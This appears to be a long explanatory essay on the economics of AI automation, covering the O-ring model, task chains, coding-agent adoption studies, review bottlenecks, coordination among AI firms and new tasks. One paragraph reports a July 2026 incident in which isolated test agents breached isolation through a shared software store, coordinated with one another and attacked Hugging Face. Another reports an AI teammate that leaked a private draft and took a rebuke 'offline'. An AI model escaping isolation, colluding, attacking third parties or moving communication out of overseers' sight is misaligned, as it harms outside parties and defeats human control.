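If a check catches every mistake and AI can try again, the job always gets done eventually. What matters then is how much work and checking it takes. With a 99% success rate per step, and AI repeating everything since the last check whenever there is a mistake, the averages are:

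| Timing of checks | Steps AI performs | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after all 100 steps | 273 | 2.7 |
| After every 10 steps | 111 | 11 |
| After every step | 101 | 101 |

Checking only at the end can be cheapest when AI's work is nearly free and checks take up people's time. But if AI gets each step right 95% of the time, it would need 169 attempts on average to complete a 100-step task without an error, so a firm would have to check along the way.

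Mistakes often have a common cause, such as a misunderstood instruction. Suppose AI misunderstands 5% of 100-step jobs and gets a fifth of the steps wrong in those, but makes no mistakes in the rest. Its average success rate per step is 99%, and it completes 95% of jobs correctly. If errors were independent, the same rate per step would mean completing only 37% correctly. Retrying may not help with the 5% it gets wrong, because AI may misunderstand the instruction in the same way each time. With independent errors, three attempts would raise the chance of at least one correct result from 37% to 75%.

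Success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer than the simple calculation implies. In the tests by Mertens and colleagues, pass rates fell only from 60% to about 53% when tasks took ten times as long. If each long task were ten short ones with independent errors, the rate would fall to 0.6%. A task that takes ten times as long may not have ten times as many chances to fail, and models can correct some of their own mistakes.

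### Kremer's O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on the same multiplication. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model,

expected output = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

- n is the number of tasks.
- q₁ to qₙ are the qualities of the work on each task, between 0 and 1.
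- k is capital, and α determines how much more capital adds to output.
- B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes.

A quality of 0.95 means that the product keeps 95% of its maximum value on average. The worker might ruin one product in 20, or take 5% off the value of every product. More workers can't make up for low quality within a single product, just as two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one.

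Improving one task is worth more when people do the others well. If a product requires five tasks, raising the quality of one from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 8.6% of the maximum value when the other four are at 0.99, but only 2.2% when they are at 0.70. Kremer concluded that firms with skilled workers will pay the most for another skilled worker, which could help explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks. For the same reason, a firm with excellent staff has the most to gain or lose from AI, depending on how reliable it is.

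Kremer also considered tasks done in sequence, where workers can spot a defect before wasting more effort on the product. The most reliable workers then do the last steps, because a mistake there destroys more finished work. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands. The same reasoning suggests giving early steps to AI while it is less reliable than people. Software firms often do roughly this when they have AI write code that people then review and release.

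### Where the freed time goes

*O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, extends Kremer's model to include how workers divide their time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

Suppose a worker divides six hours equally among three tasks. The quality of each task is a score equal to the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the three scores, so the worker produces 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A machine can do any of the tasks at a fixed quality, and the worker then divides the six hours equally among the rest.

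| Machine's quality | Output if the machine does no tasks | One task | Two tasks | All three | Most the worker can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 36 | 96 | 64 | 32 |
| 6 | 8 | 54 | 216 | 216 | 0 |

The last column shows the worker's value, which is the highest output with the worker minus what the machine produces alone. At quality 1, the machine is half as good as the worker was when doing all three tasks, but giving it one task still raises output because the worker has more time for the other two. The worker's value rises until the machine reaches quality 4, then falls to zero at quality 6, when the machine is as good as someone who spends all day on one task.

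If the machine costs nothing, the first task is worth automating once the machine's quality reaches about 0.9, the second at 1.5 and the third only at 6. Costs can make firms automate several tasks at once. Suppose the machine has quality 4 and costs 40 per task, in the same units as output. Automating one task loses money because it adds only 28 to output, but automating two adds 88 at a cost of 80.

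The firm also saves the worker's whole wage once it automates the last task. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that this gives firms a strong incentive to automate jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul trucking. A management consultant has many more tasks, so automating one is less likely to eliminate the job.

Some evidence suggests that people concentrate on the tasks they keep. In the field experiment *Automation Enables Specialization*, supermarket cashiers normally scanned purchases and collected payment, and they took longer over payments when they scanned faster. Automating one task led them to put more effort into the other.

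The weakest assumption is that quality keeps rising with the time spent on a task. A pharmacist can't improve a vaccination by spending six hours on it, so the time freed by automation is useful only if more people want vaccinations.

The remaining work may also become harder. According to *The Last Human Gate* (2026), the cases automation leaves to people may cost more than average. In *How to AI?*, Dutt gives an example in which output is the product of the quality of two tasks. Each starts at 0.5, so output is 0.25. AI raises one to 0.9, but the change in workflow lowers the other to 0.2, and output falls to 0.18.

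### Chains of tasks

So far the person has done each remaining task separately. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, consider a firm that gives AI several consecutive steps and has a person check only the final result. If the result is wrong, AI repeats the whole chain. The expected human time is

time to prompt and check once / probability that every step in the chain succeeds

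Their example has three steps. The times below are in minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI's success rate | Expected time using AI for this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

Considered separately, steps 1 and 2 are faster by hand and step 3 is faster with AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. Giving all three to AI takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes on average, although the chain fails about three times out of four. AI does step 2, even though a person is much better at it, because stopping for the person would lose the time saved on step 1.

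This result depends on easy checking and independent retries. If AI succeeds at step 2 only 30% of the time because it can't handle the other 70% of cases, retrying those cases won't help. Checking may also take longer when the mistake could be anywhere in the chain. A person reading a finished report may not notice that AI used the wrong data at the start. If checking took more than about nine minutes instead of four, the chain would take longer than the 35.4 minutes.

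The order of the steps matters too. In another example, AI is fairly good at two of four steps and bad at the other two. If the good and bad steps alternate, the worker does everything by hand in 28 minutes. If the two steps AI is good at are next to each other, AI does both and the total falls to about 24 minutes. So workers may use AI much more in one workflow than in another, even if it can do the same share of steps in both.

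Progress can also have sudden effects. In the second workflow, AI does nothing until its success rate on the easier steps passes about 61%, and then it takes over both of them.

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of what AI can do with data on the use of Claude. They found that AI did consecutive steps far more often than chance would produce, and that it was more likely to do a given kind of step when it also did the neighbouring ones. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so a language model supplied it. The results also held for business processes whose order practitioners had documented. However, neighbouring steps may share features, such as software, that make AI convenient for all of them.

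### Jobs that are hard to take apart

Chains of AI steps are of little use if a firm can't separate those steps from the rest of a job. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) build their theory in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* around the cost of separating tasks. In a "weak bundle", AI can take over one task while a person does the other. The job becomes narrower, and employment can fall if demand for the product doesn't rise much. In a "strong bundle", separating the tasks costs too much, so AI helps the worker without replacing them.

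In a talk at Princeton, Garicano named three things that can keep a job's tasks bundled together: the need to coordinate actions closely, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that firms can measure only for the job as a whole. Radiologists, for example, talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases as well as reading scans. Travel agents' tasks were less tightly bundled. Dutt reports that travel agency employment has fallen 60% from its peak around 2000, when agents still did most of the booking, but that the remaining agents earn 99% of the average private-sector wage, up from 87%.

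Firms can also change which tasks a job includes. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that a strong bundle can protect a senior job while eliminating the junior job that used to include the automated task. For example, a law firm might keep the partner who advises clients but stop hiring associates to review documents.

A strong bundle protects workers only until AI can do every task in it. If AI could also talk to patients and decide the hard cases, a hospital would no longer need to separate these tasks from reading scans.

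### What happened when firms adopted AI coding tools

Speeding up one stage may do little for the whole process. In a motor factory, a robot that took over soldering raised that stage's output by 81–99%, according to *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026). Soldering had taken only about a tenth of the total production time, so the estimated gain for the whole process was about 5%.

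Software offers a much larger test. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The data included code changes, assigned work and calendar entries, and came from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' work.

The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted it with changes at firms that hadn't yet. This "staggered difference-in-differences" method assumes that both groups would have changed similarly without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that this assumption is plausible because security checks, legal approval and trials take some firms much longer than others.

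They distinguished AI agents from assistants, which only suggest code to a programmer. A commit is a saved change to the code, and a pull request is a larger set of changes that a programmer submits for review.

| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | up 12% | up 30% |
| Commits | up 9% | up 20% |
| Pull requests | up 5% | up 23% |
| Completed work items and projects | no clear change | no clear change; Chen and Stratton rule out a rise above 12% |

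All three coding gains from agents were statistically significant, but only the rise in commits was significant for assistants. Employment didn't clearly change. For agents, the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total employment, but not a fall of up to 13.8% in engineering jobs.

Agents may have affected output even though it didn't clearly change. A 10% rise would fit the data and would be valuable to most firms. But output almost certainly rose less than the amount of code did. Chen and Stratton also checked whether firms were completing larger pieces of work rather than more pieces, and found no sign that they were.

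For agents, they trace the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Jellyfish summarised an earlier draft, which covered 500 firms, as showing that code quality didn't seem to suffer. The later results make that less certain, although reviewers may be stricter with code they know AI wrote.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing platform GitHub. With all generations of AI tools combined, commits rose by 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%. This comparison is slightly misleading because the researchers did not calculate how fully autonomous agents affected releases, as Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more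 than releases.

The coding gains are much larger than those Chen and Stratton found, partly because they cover developers who had started using the tools, while Chen and Stratton average over everyone at a firm. Demirer, Musolff and Yang use the shrinking gains at each stage to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows. That is close to the 0.3 Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy, but it comes from firms with little time to reorganise.

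### Will review remain a bottleneck?

AI can review code too. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. By March, a team of AI agents was reviewing nearly every pull request there. Vaughan's *The 80% Threshold* (2026) cites a June report in which Anthropic said its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Code is normally reviewed before it is merged, so review was not holding merges to their old pace.

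The figure comes from a company that sells AI review, and more merged code doesn't necessarily mean a better product. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* still recommends that a human owner approve every change after AI has reviewed it.

Independent studies are less encouraging. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects. Reviews that AI agents started, or that involved several agents, often led to faster decisions but not to higher review quality. The study judged quality by warning signs, such as very large changes or an author relying on the same reviewer, so it doesn't show whether AI missed more bugs than people did.

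*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45% of the pull requests that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only people had reviewed. This doesn't prove that AI reviews were worse, since maintainers may have personally reviewed the changes they most wanted.

Developers are reviewing more of the code that AI agents write. The share of agents' pull requests that went without review fell from over 50% in 2025 to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's code, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human code. At Jellyfish, developers who used an AI reviewer submitted about twice as many pull requests, but the median one took 17.8 hours to complete, compared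 with 5.5 hours without the tool. The company attributes this to more changes competing for human reviewers' attention.

These studies describe tools from early 2026 or before, so they are weak evidence of a lasting limit. Under the break-even rule, firms will probably be able to drop human review much sooner for an internal dashboard than for payment software. Both will probably take longer if the AI reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code.

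Removing the review bottleneck would also expose others. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied four large app marketplaces and found more new apps overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any marketplace. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find the good ones, and faster review wouldn't help with either problem.

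## Coordination among AI systems as a second threshold

Most of the comparisons so far are between AI and one person, at one task or in one job. But firms compete with other firms, and people in a firm can do together what none of them could do alone. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) therefore compares AI with whole organisations. Its model separates competence, which is how well an agent does tasks, from coordination, which is how well agents work together. In the model, AI can beat every person at every task and still work best in small groups. Much larger firms appear only once AI also coordinates well enough.

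### Why compare AI with a firm?

The paper's main example is an economy of 14 people, each with a score for two tasks and for coordination.

| Role | Number of people | Coding | Writing | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

A firm's competence depends on its members' average scores:

competence = 2 / (1/average coding score + 1/average writing score)

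This is the CES formula with σ = 0.5, so a firm that is bad at either task produces little. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a coder and a writer together average 5 at both tasks and so have a competence of 5. Imas and colleagues call this gain "mosaic intelligence". An AI that scored 2 at both tasks would outperform each of the 14 people working alone, but not a balanced team of coders and writers.

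Copies of one AI model can't gain in this way because they all have the same strengths and weaknesses. Their advantage is that a firm can run as many as it can pay for, while the economy has only six coders.

Testing people one at a time also doesn't measure what coordinators contribute. In the model, a coordinator is bad at both tasks and would earn 0.70 times the cost of running one copy of the AI if they worked alone. In a firm, they earn 2.41 times that cost because they make everyone else there more productive. For this reason, Imas calls the solo AI agent "the wrong economic object" in a Substack post.

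The scores are invented, so the example can't show how much real people gain from combining their skills. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) offers some evidence on pairs of one person and one AI. People's scores rose by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, even when the AI was worse than a typical person and even on questions it couldn't answer alone. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave advice, the pairs gained nothing when the advice was wrong. Combining uneven skills may therefore help only when both sides can respond to each other.

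### Why human firms stop growing

The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. In the example, the answer comes from the formula for output per member:

competence × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

Here m is the number of members and c is their average coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last factor combines two effects of having more colleagues, which are that members can build on more of each other's work but must spread their attention more thinly. If c is below 1, the second effect is stronger and the factor shrinks as the firm grows.

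Output per member is highest when the team size m equals 1.75/(1 − c) − 1. For a team of three coders, three writers and one coordinator, c is 0.78 and the best size is seven.

| | Firm of 7 | Merged firm of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.43 | 4.43 |
| Gain from dividing work | × 4.62 | × 5.12 |
| Loss from coordination | × 0.635 | × 0.553 |
| Output per member | 13.0 | 12.5 |
| Total output | 91.0 | 175.7 |

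Two firms of seven together produce 182.0, more than the merged firm. Merging them raises the gain from dividing work by 11%, but the extra coordination cuts output by 13%.

Higher competence would raise output at every size without changing the best size, but better coordination would change the best size a great deal. It is 34 members if c is 0.95 and 174 if c is 0.99. If c is exactly 1, output per member keeps rising as the firm grows but never exceeds about 5.75 times competence, and if c is above 1, it rises without limit.

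Once returns to size stop falling, merging firms raises output. If c were 1, the same 14 people would produce 317.5 in one firm but only 286.7 in two. If AI's coordination is above 1, an AI firm can always lower its costs by growing, so it can undercut any smaller rival. Imas and colleagues prove that one firm then makes almost everything in a large enough market. If coordination is below 1, each firm's share of a growing market shrinks towards zero.

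They say human firms face falling returns because people have limited attention, lose information when they pass work on, and have their own careers to think about. Copies of a model could pass on everything they know about a job and all pursue the same goal. They consider it an empirical question whether that will be enough to take AI past 1.

The exact numbers come from a formula that Imas and colleagues call a little "ad hoc". They also expect regulation, competition between AI suppliers, limited capacity and rigid contracts to stop any real firm from taking over a whole market.

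### The four regimes

In the example, an AI has the same skill at both tasks, and its skill and coordination determine its regime.

| Regime | Task skill | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | From 1.69 (the average competence of a person working alone) to 9 (the best person's score) | At least 0.78 (the human average) but below 1 |
| Supercompetent AI | Above 9 | At most 1 |
| Supercooperative AI | At most 9 | Above 1 |
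| Superintelligence | Above 9 | Above 1 |

The coordination threshold is absolute. An AI that coordinates better than any person is still not supercooperative if its score is 0.98.

Each copy of the AI costs 1 to run, and people stop working if they would earn less than 0.25. Firms can sell in a large market, where demand is effectively unlimited at a price just below 0.3, or in a niche market, where buyers want at most 200 units. The table shows the paper's result for one AI in each regime. "Specialists" are the coders and writers.

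| | AI's task skill | AI's coordination | Specialists' wage | Coordinators' wage | People employed | AI firms in the large market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 | – |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 | About 7 copies each |
| Supercompetent AI | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 | About 7 copies each |
| Supercooperative AI | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 13 | One giant firm |
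| Superintelligence | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 | One giant firm |

With minimal AGI, an AI firm produces 4.95 units per copy, far less than the 13.0 per member in the best human firm. But at a price of 0.3, those units sell for about 1.5 and cost only 1 to make. AI firms therefore enter the market until the price falls to 0.20, and everybody keeps their job but earns less.

A supercompetent AI produces 35.2 per copy, while a specialist in a human team produces 13.8, or 0.39 times as much. Coordinators move to AI firms, where they help very productive copies work together better, and they now earn more than specialists.

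The supercooperative AI performs tasks only as well as an average person working alone, yet it takes the whole large market because its cost per unit keeps falling as the firm grows. Half the coordinators lose their jobs because AI no longer needs their help. If coordination improves further, firms in the model eventually shrink again, because fewer copies of the AI can make everything buyers want.

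Under superintelligence, all 12 specialists still work in the niche market and make 165 of its 187 units. This result is fragile because a single AI firm with fewer than four copies could supply the entire niche at a unit cost only about 8% above that of specialists paid 0.25. If people refused to work for less than 0.30, AI would be cheaper. Imas and colleagues also don't calculate what happens to jobs if AI improves beyond this regime.

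The wage figures may overstate specialists' losses because they measure pay against the cost of an AI copy, which the model holds at 1. The price of the product also falls. A specialist's wage buys 13.8 units of it without AI, 14.4 with minimal AGI and 13.9 with supercompetent AI. Whether specialists become poorer depends on the prices of the other things they buy, such as housing, which the example leaves out.

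### Gradual and sudden job losses

Employment hardly changes in the table partly because people accept such low pay. When Imas and colleagues raise the lowest acceptable wage from 0.25 to 1, specialists lose all their jobs, and how quickly depends on which ability improves.

In one case, AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its task skill rises from 3 to 3.4. People and AI work in the same firm, which gradually replaces its human specialists and employs none once AI's skill reaches about 3.3. In the other case, AI's skill stays at 4 while its coordination rises from 0.80. People and AI work in separate firms, and all 12 human specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when AI firms become cheaper than human ones and employment drops to zero.

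The sudden loss happens well below the threshold of 1, when the best AI firm has only about 11 copies. A small improvement in coordination can therefore matter a lot even if no giant firm appears.

In another version of the model, with many tasks and one type of worker, people drop out completely when

p + (human coordination − AI's coordination) × ln(1 + m) ≤ lowest acceptable wage / cost of an AI copy

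- p is a person's productivity relative to AI at the task where the person compares best.
- m is the best size of an AI-only firm.

Suppose AI is twice as productive at every task, so p is 0.5, and people will work for 0.6 of the cost of an AI copy. If people had no advantage in coordination, nobody would have a job. With the paper's other numbers, including a human coordination score of 0.95, people stay employed until AI's coordination score reaches about 0.88.

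Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment or the structure of markets. In the sudden case, the wage does fall from 1.14 to 1 before anyone loses a job. Early data fit this order less well. In the studies that Imas and colleagues cite, junior employment in exposed occupations fell by 7.7–19%, but starting pay fell by only 4.2%. Wages in the model adjust freely, whereas firms may find it easier to hire fewer people than to offer lower pay.

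### How well do AI agents work together?

Today's agents seem to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite experiments by the philosopher Toby Ord, published in September 2026, in which output grew roughly as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents produced about three to five times as much. A supercooperative AI would need a power above 1, which means ten times as many agents would produce more than ten times as much.

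The paper also cites two studies from 2025. In Cemri and colleagues' study, teams of agents failed at 41–87% of tasks because they worked at cross purposes, lost information when handing over work or checked the work badly. In Kim and colleagues' study, adding agents lowered performance by 39–70% on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before. Both studies used models that are now old, so Ord's results are the better guide.

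An incident in July 2026 is harder to interpret. During cybersecurity tests, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared store of software and turned it into a message board. They posted 70,000 messages and shared false beliefs about how the test would grade them, and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination because the agents didn't simply do their assigned tasks. It was certainly a failure of control, but hundreds of agents organised a joint project without instructions. This suggests that agents can already coordinate on a large scale, though not reliably on what their developers want.

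### Large teams in mathematics

The most impressive work by large teams of agents has been in mathematics. Live Science, in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A computer checked the proof.

A team can succeed at such a problem with very little coordination. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof. Then there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 agents succeeds, even if they never exchange a message, because the computer can pick out the correct proof. Doubling the number of agents raises the chance only to 86%. Computer checks also make cooperation easier, since an agent can build on a verified step without having to trust the agent that found it. Most office work lacks such easy and reliable checks.

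OpenAI's Noam Brown, whom Imas and colleagues cite, attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and the rest to what a single agent can do over a long period. OpenAI researchers also report that agents trained as a team easily slip into working independently instead of dividing up the job.

The mathematical results are therefore weak evidence that AI is close to the threshold, but better evidence that it can have large effects without crossing it. If Ord's range held for 10,000 agents, they would produce roughly 80 to 500 times as much as one agent, at 10,000 times the cost. That cost is poor value for routine work but may be worth paying to get an important result within days. Imas and colleagues acknowledge that Ord's figures probably understate the value of teams because they leave out speed.

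### From individual gains to company-wide gains

Companies are having trouble fitting AI into groups of people. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, describes this in *The Organizational AI Gap* (November 2026), an essay based partly on conversations with executives. In almost every company that has adopted AI aggressively, he writes, a few teams of two or three people have become 10 to 100 times more productive. They finish projects that had occupied dozens of people for months, and cause political fights with the departments whose work they take over. The company as a whole gains much less, because AI is still a "single-player" technology that each employee uses through a private account.

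Nobody has measured these gains of 10 to 100 times, and they are far above the average effects in studies of coding tools. Both the gains and the averages could be accurate if teams with such gains are very rare. But if just three of a company's 1,000 equally productive employees each began doing the work of 50, the company's output would rise by almost 15%, so either the gains are smaller than executives think or much of the extra work is of little use to the rest of the company.

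*80% of employees feel more productive from AI* (Loran, 2026) contrasts that figure with the much smaller share of companies that see AI's effect in their profits. The contrast fits Mollick's account, although employees can feel more productive without producing more.

Mollick also describes a study in which researchers at Google placed an AI teammate on more than 20 teams for five months. The AI did a lot of useful work but often misjudged its colleagues. When someone casually asked about a poster's progress, it shared an unfinished draft that the poster's owner hadn't wanted anyone to see. It also bothered senior staff with minor problems. When the head of an engineering team publicly asked it to be quiet, it replied in private and suggested discussing such feedback "offline".

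These are failures to coordinate with people, which an AI-only firm might largely avoid because its agents wouldn't risk embarrassing human colleagues. The model can't represent this difference because it gives each agent a single coordination score, which assumes that an AI that works well with copies of itself also works well with people. Mollick's account helps explain why companies have gained so little from AI so far, but it is weak evidence about whether AI-only firms will work.

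What companies want from AI may also matter. In *Ten thousand AI accounts is not an AI strategy* (2026), Neely summarises Mollick's argument that one person directing many agents can cut costs without anyone else changing how they work, but that doing more with the same staff requires new roles and processes, which most companies haven't created. If this is right, many companies will find it easier to use AI to save labour than to expand.

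Imas and colleagues see early support for their model in new firms built around AI, which employ 25% fewer people than similar startups and have flatter hierarchies. They attribute this to AI's competence improving faster than its coordination. But firm size in the model includes AI copies as well as people. By that measure, a startup with 15 employees and 200 agents is much larger than one with 20 employees and no agents. Testing the model would require data on how many agents firms run, which Imas and colleagues recommend collecting, along with benchmarks of how output changes as the number of identical copies grows.

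## New tasks and how fast AI can learn them

The comparisons so far mostly treat the list of tasks as fixed, but new tasks keep appearing. If people always do new tasks first, the economy could keep needing human workers even if AI eventually learns every task. How much work is left for people depends on how long AI takes to learn each new task.

### The race between automation and new tasks

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the standard model of this process in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). In their model, the economy uses a constant number of tasks, ordered from oldest to newest. Two kinds of invention change who does them. One lets machines take over the oldest tasks that people still do. The other adds a new task, which replaces the oldest one.

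Automation lowers the labour share in this model, and new tasks raise it. If both advance at the same pace, the labour share stays constant even though every task is eventually automated. When automation advances faster, it lowers the cost of using labour, so inventors gain less from replacing workers and more from creating new tasks for them. This partly restores the balance. But if machines become cheap enough relative to wages, the correction fails and machines end up doing every task.

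Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people have the advantage in new tasks. This assumption was reasonable for earlier machines, because engineers had to design each one for a particular task and could hardly begin until people had done the task long enough to make it routine. It may not hold for AI that can attempt a task from a written description.

In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller compared the job titles on US census lists from 1940 to 2018 and found that about 60% of workers in 2018 had jobs with titles that did not exist in 1940. New titles appeared mostly where inventions improved what an occupation produced, and more slowly where inventions automated its tasks. Titles are an imperfect measure of new tasks, because a new title can describe old work, and a job such as a pharmacist's can change a lot while keeping the same title.

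In a 2019 paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated who was winning:

| Period | Effect of automation on demand for labour | Effect of new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | down about 0.5% a year | up about 0.5% a year |
| 1987–2017 | down 0.7% a year | up 0.35% a year |

By these figures, people began to fall behind long before modern AI. But the method infers both effects from changes in the labour share within industries, after allowing for wages and the cost of capital. Anything else that lowered the share, such as weaker unions, would look like automation.

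### How long people keep a new task

Suppose new tasks replace old ones at a rate of 3% a year, and people do each task for its first T years before AI takes over. In the long run, people do this share of all tasks:

1 − e^(−0.03T)

The formula follows from the ages of the tasks. If old and young tasks are equally likely to disappear, a share e^(−0.03T) of the tasks in use at any time is more than T years old. AI does these older tasks, and people do the rest.

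| Years people keep a new task (T) | Share people do if new tasks arrive at 1.2% a year | At 3% a year | At 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21% | 45% | 86% |
| 2 | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 5% |

The 1.2% column fits the census evidence, because a steady 1.2% a year would make about 60% of jobs new over 78 years. Tasks probably change faster than job titles, so 3% a year is a reasonable guess for tasks, though nobody has measured it.

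If AI learns new tasks quickly, people can't easily preserve their share of tasks by inventing new ones faster. With a learning time of six months per task, new tasks would have to replace about 70% of all tasks every year to leave people with 45% of them.

In the past, new tasks took a long time to automate. At the automation rate of 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti estimated for the private business sector, people would still be doing half of all new tasks 41 years after they appeared.

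The example makes several strong assumptions:

- AI takes over every task after T years, including physical ones.
- All tasks cost the same.
- People can do a new task immediately. If workers needed a year of training and AI needed six months, people might never do the task at all.
- Tasks disappear at random. If the oldest went first, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, people would do 60% of tasks at T = 20, but still about 6% at T = 2 and 1.5% at T = 0.5.
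- T is the same for every task.

Dropping the last assumption changes the result most. If AI learns 90% of new tasks within six months but needs 20 years for the other 10%, people do about 6% of all tasks, and more than three quarters of their work consists of tasks that AI learns slowly. The average learning time would therefore be a poor guide to how much work people keep.

Even a small share of tasks can limit output if those tasks are essential. But new tasks are less likely to limit output than old ones, because the economy ran without them the year before. If people were slow to do the new tasks, firms would introduce new products more slowly but could keep making the old ones.

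### Machines that learn from people's work

The lag T has to come from somewhere. *Data-Driven Automation*, a 2026 paper by three MIT economists, explains it by the data AI needs. In their model, a machine's productivity at a task is

f × D^η

- D is the amount of data on the task, which grows each time a person or a machine does it.
- f is larger for tasks where machines can make better use of the data.
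- η (eta) lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much more data helps. If η is 0.2, doubling the data makes the machine 15% more productive. If η is 0.5, it becomes 41% more productive.

A person's productivity doesn't depend on D, so people are better at a task until there is enough data for machines to overtake them. The economists base the formula on experiments in which language models' errors fell steadily as the training data grew. They admit that inferring higher productivity from fewer errors requires a "substantial" assumption.

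In this model, workers produce the data used to train their replacements. Each prescription a pharmacist checks, for instance, is another example for a machine to learn from. The model assumes that every firm can use all this data for free. Real firms keep much of their data private and never record many tasks at all, both of which would make T longer. On the other hand, AI companies already hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce examples of work that AI can't yet do, so they don't have to wait for data to accumulate.

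### When automation becomes complete

If data on one task don't help with others, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero as long as the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is no higher than 1/η. With η at 0.2, that limit is 5, far above the estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 that economists usually start from.

To see why, suppose σ is below 1 and automation has stopped at 90% of tasks. Machines would keep getting better at those tasks, so using a machine would get cheaper relative to hiring a person. People would keep producing data on the remaining 10%, so machines would improve at these too. Sooner or later a machine would be cheaper at one of them, so automation couldn't stop at 90% or at any other point short of 100%.

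If σ is above 1/η and tasks differ enough in how well machines can use their data, automation can stay incomplete permanently. Firms then use increasing amounts of what machines already do best, which produces more data on those tasks and little on the others. Complementarity between tasks makes the tasks people do more valuable for a time, but it also keeps the economy producing the data that will be used to automate them.

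### The long tail of human tasks

Complete automation "in the limit" can take extremely long. With a fixed stock of machines and computing power, the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks in proportion to

t^(−η/(1−η))

where t is time. The table shows how many times longer the process must run to reduce the human share further.

| η | To halve the human share | To cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
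| 0.2 | 16 times as long | 10,000 times as long |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |

If η were 0.2 and people still did 10% of tasks after ten years, they would still do 5% after 160 years. The fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year would keep falling, to about 0.5% after 50 years. In Aghion, Jones and Jones's model that fraction is constant, so the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks much faster.

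The economists use 0.2 in their simulations but don't estimate it from data. The tail almost disappears at 0.8, so the model shows that a long tail is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

The fixed stock of machines matters even more. In the tail, machines could do the remaining tasks, but the available computing power is worth more elsewhere. The economists say that a fixed stock may be realistic in the shorter run, while supply chains limit how fast companies can add computing power. Over the many decades that the tail needs to develop, it isn't. When they let the economy invest in more machines, automation becomes complete by a definite date, even if tasks are strong complements. (To get this result, they treat all tasks as equally easy to automate.)

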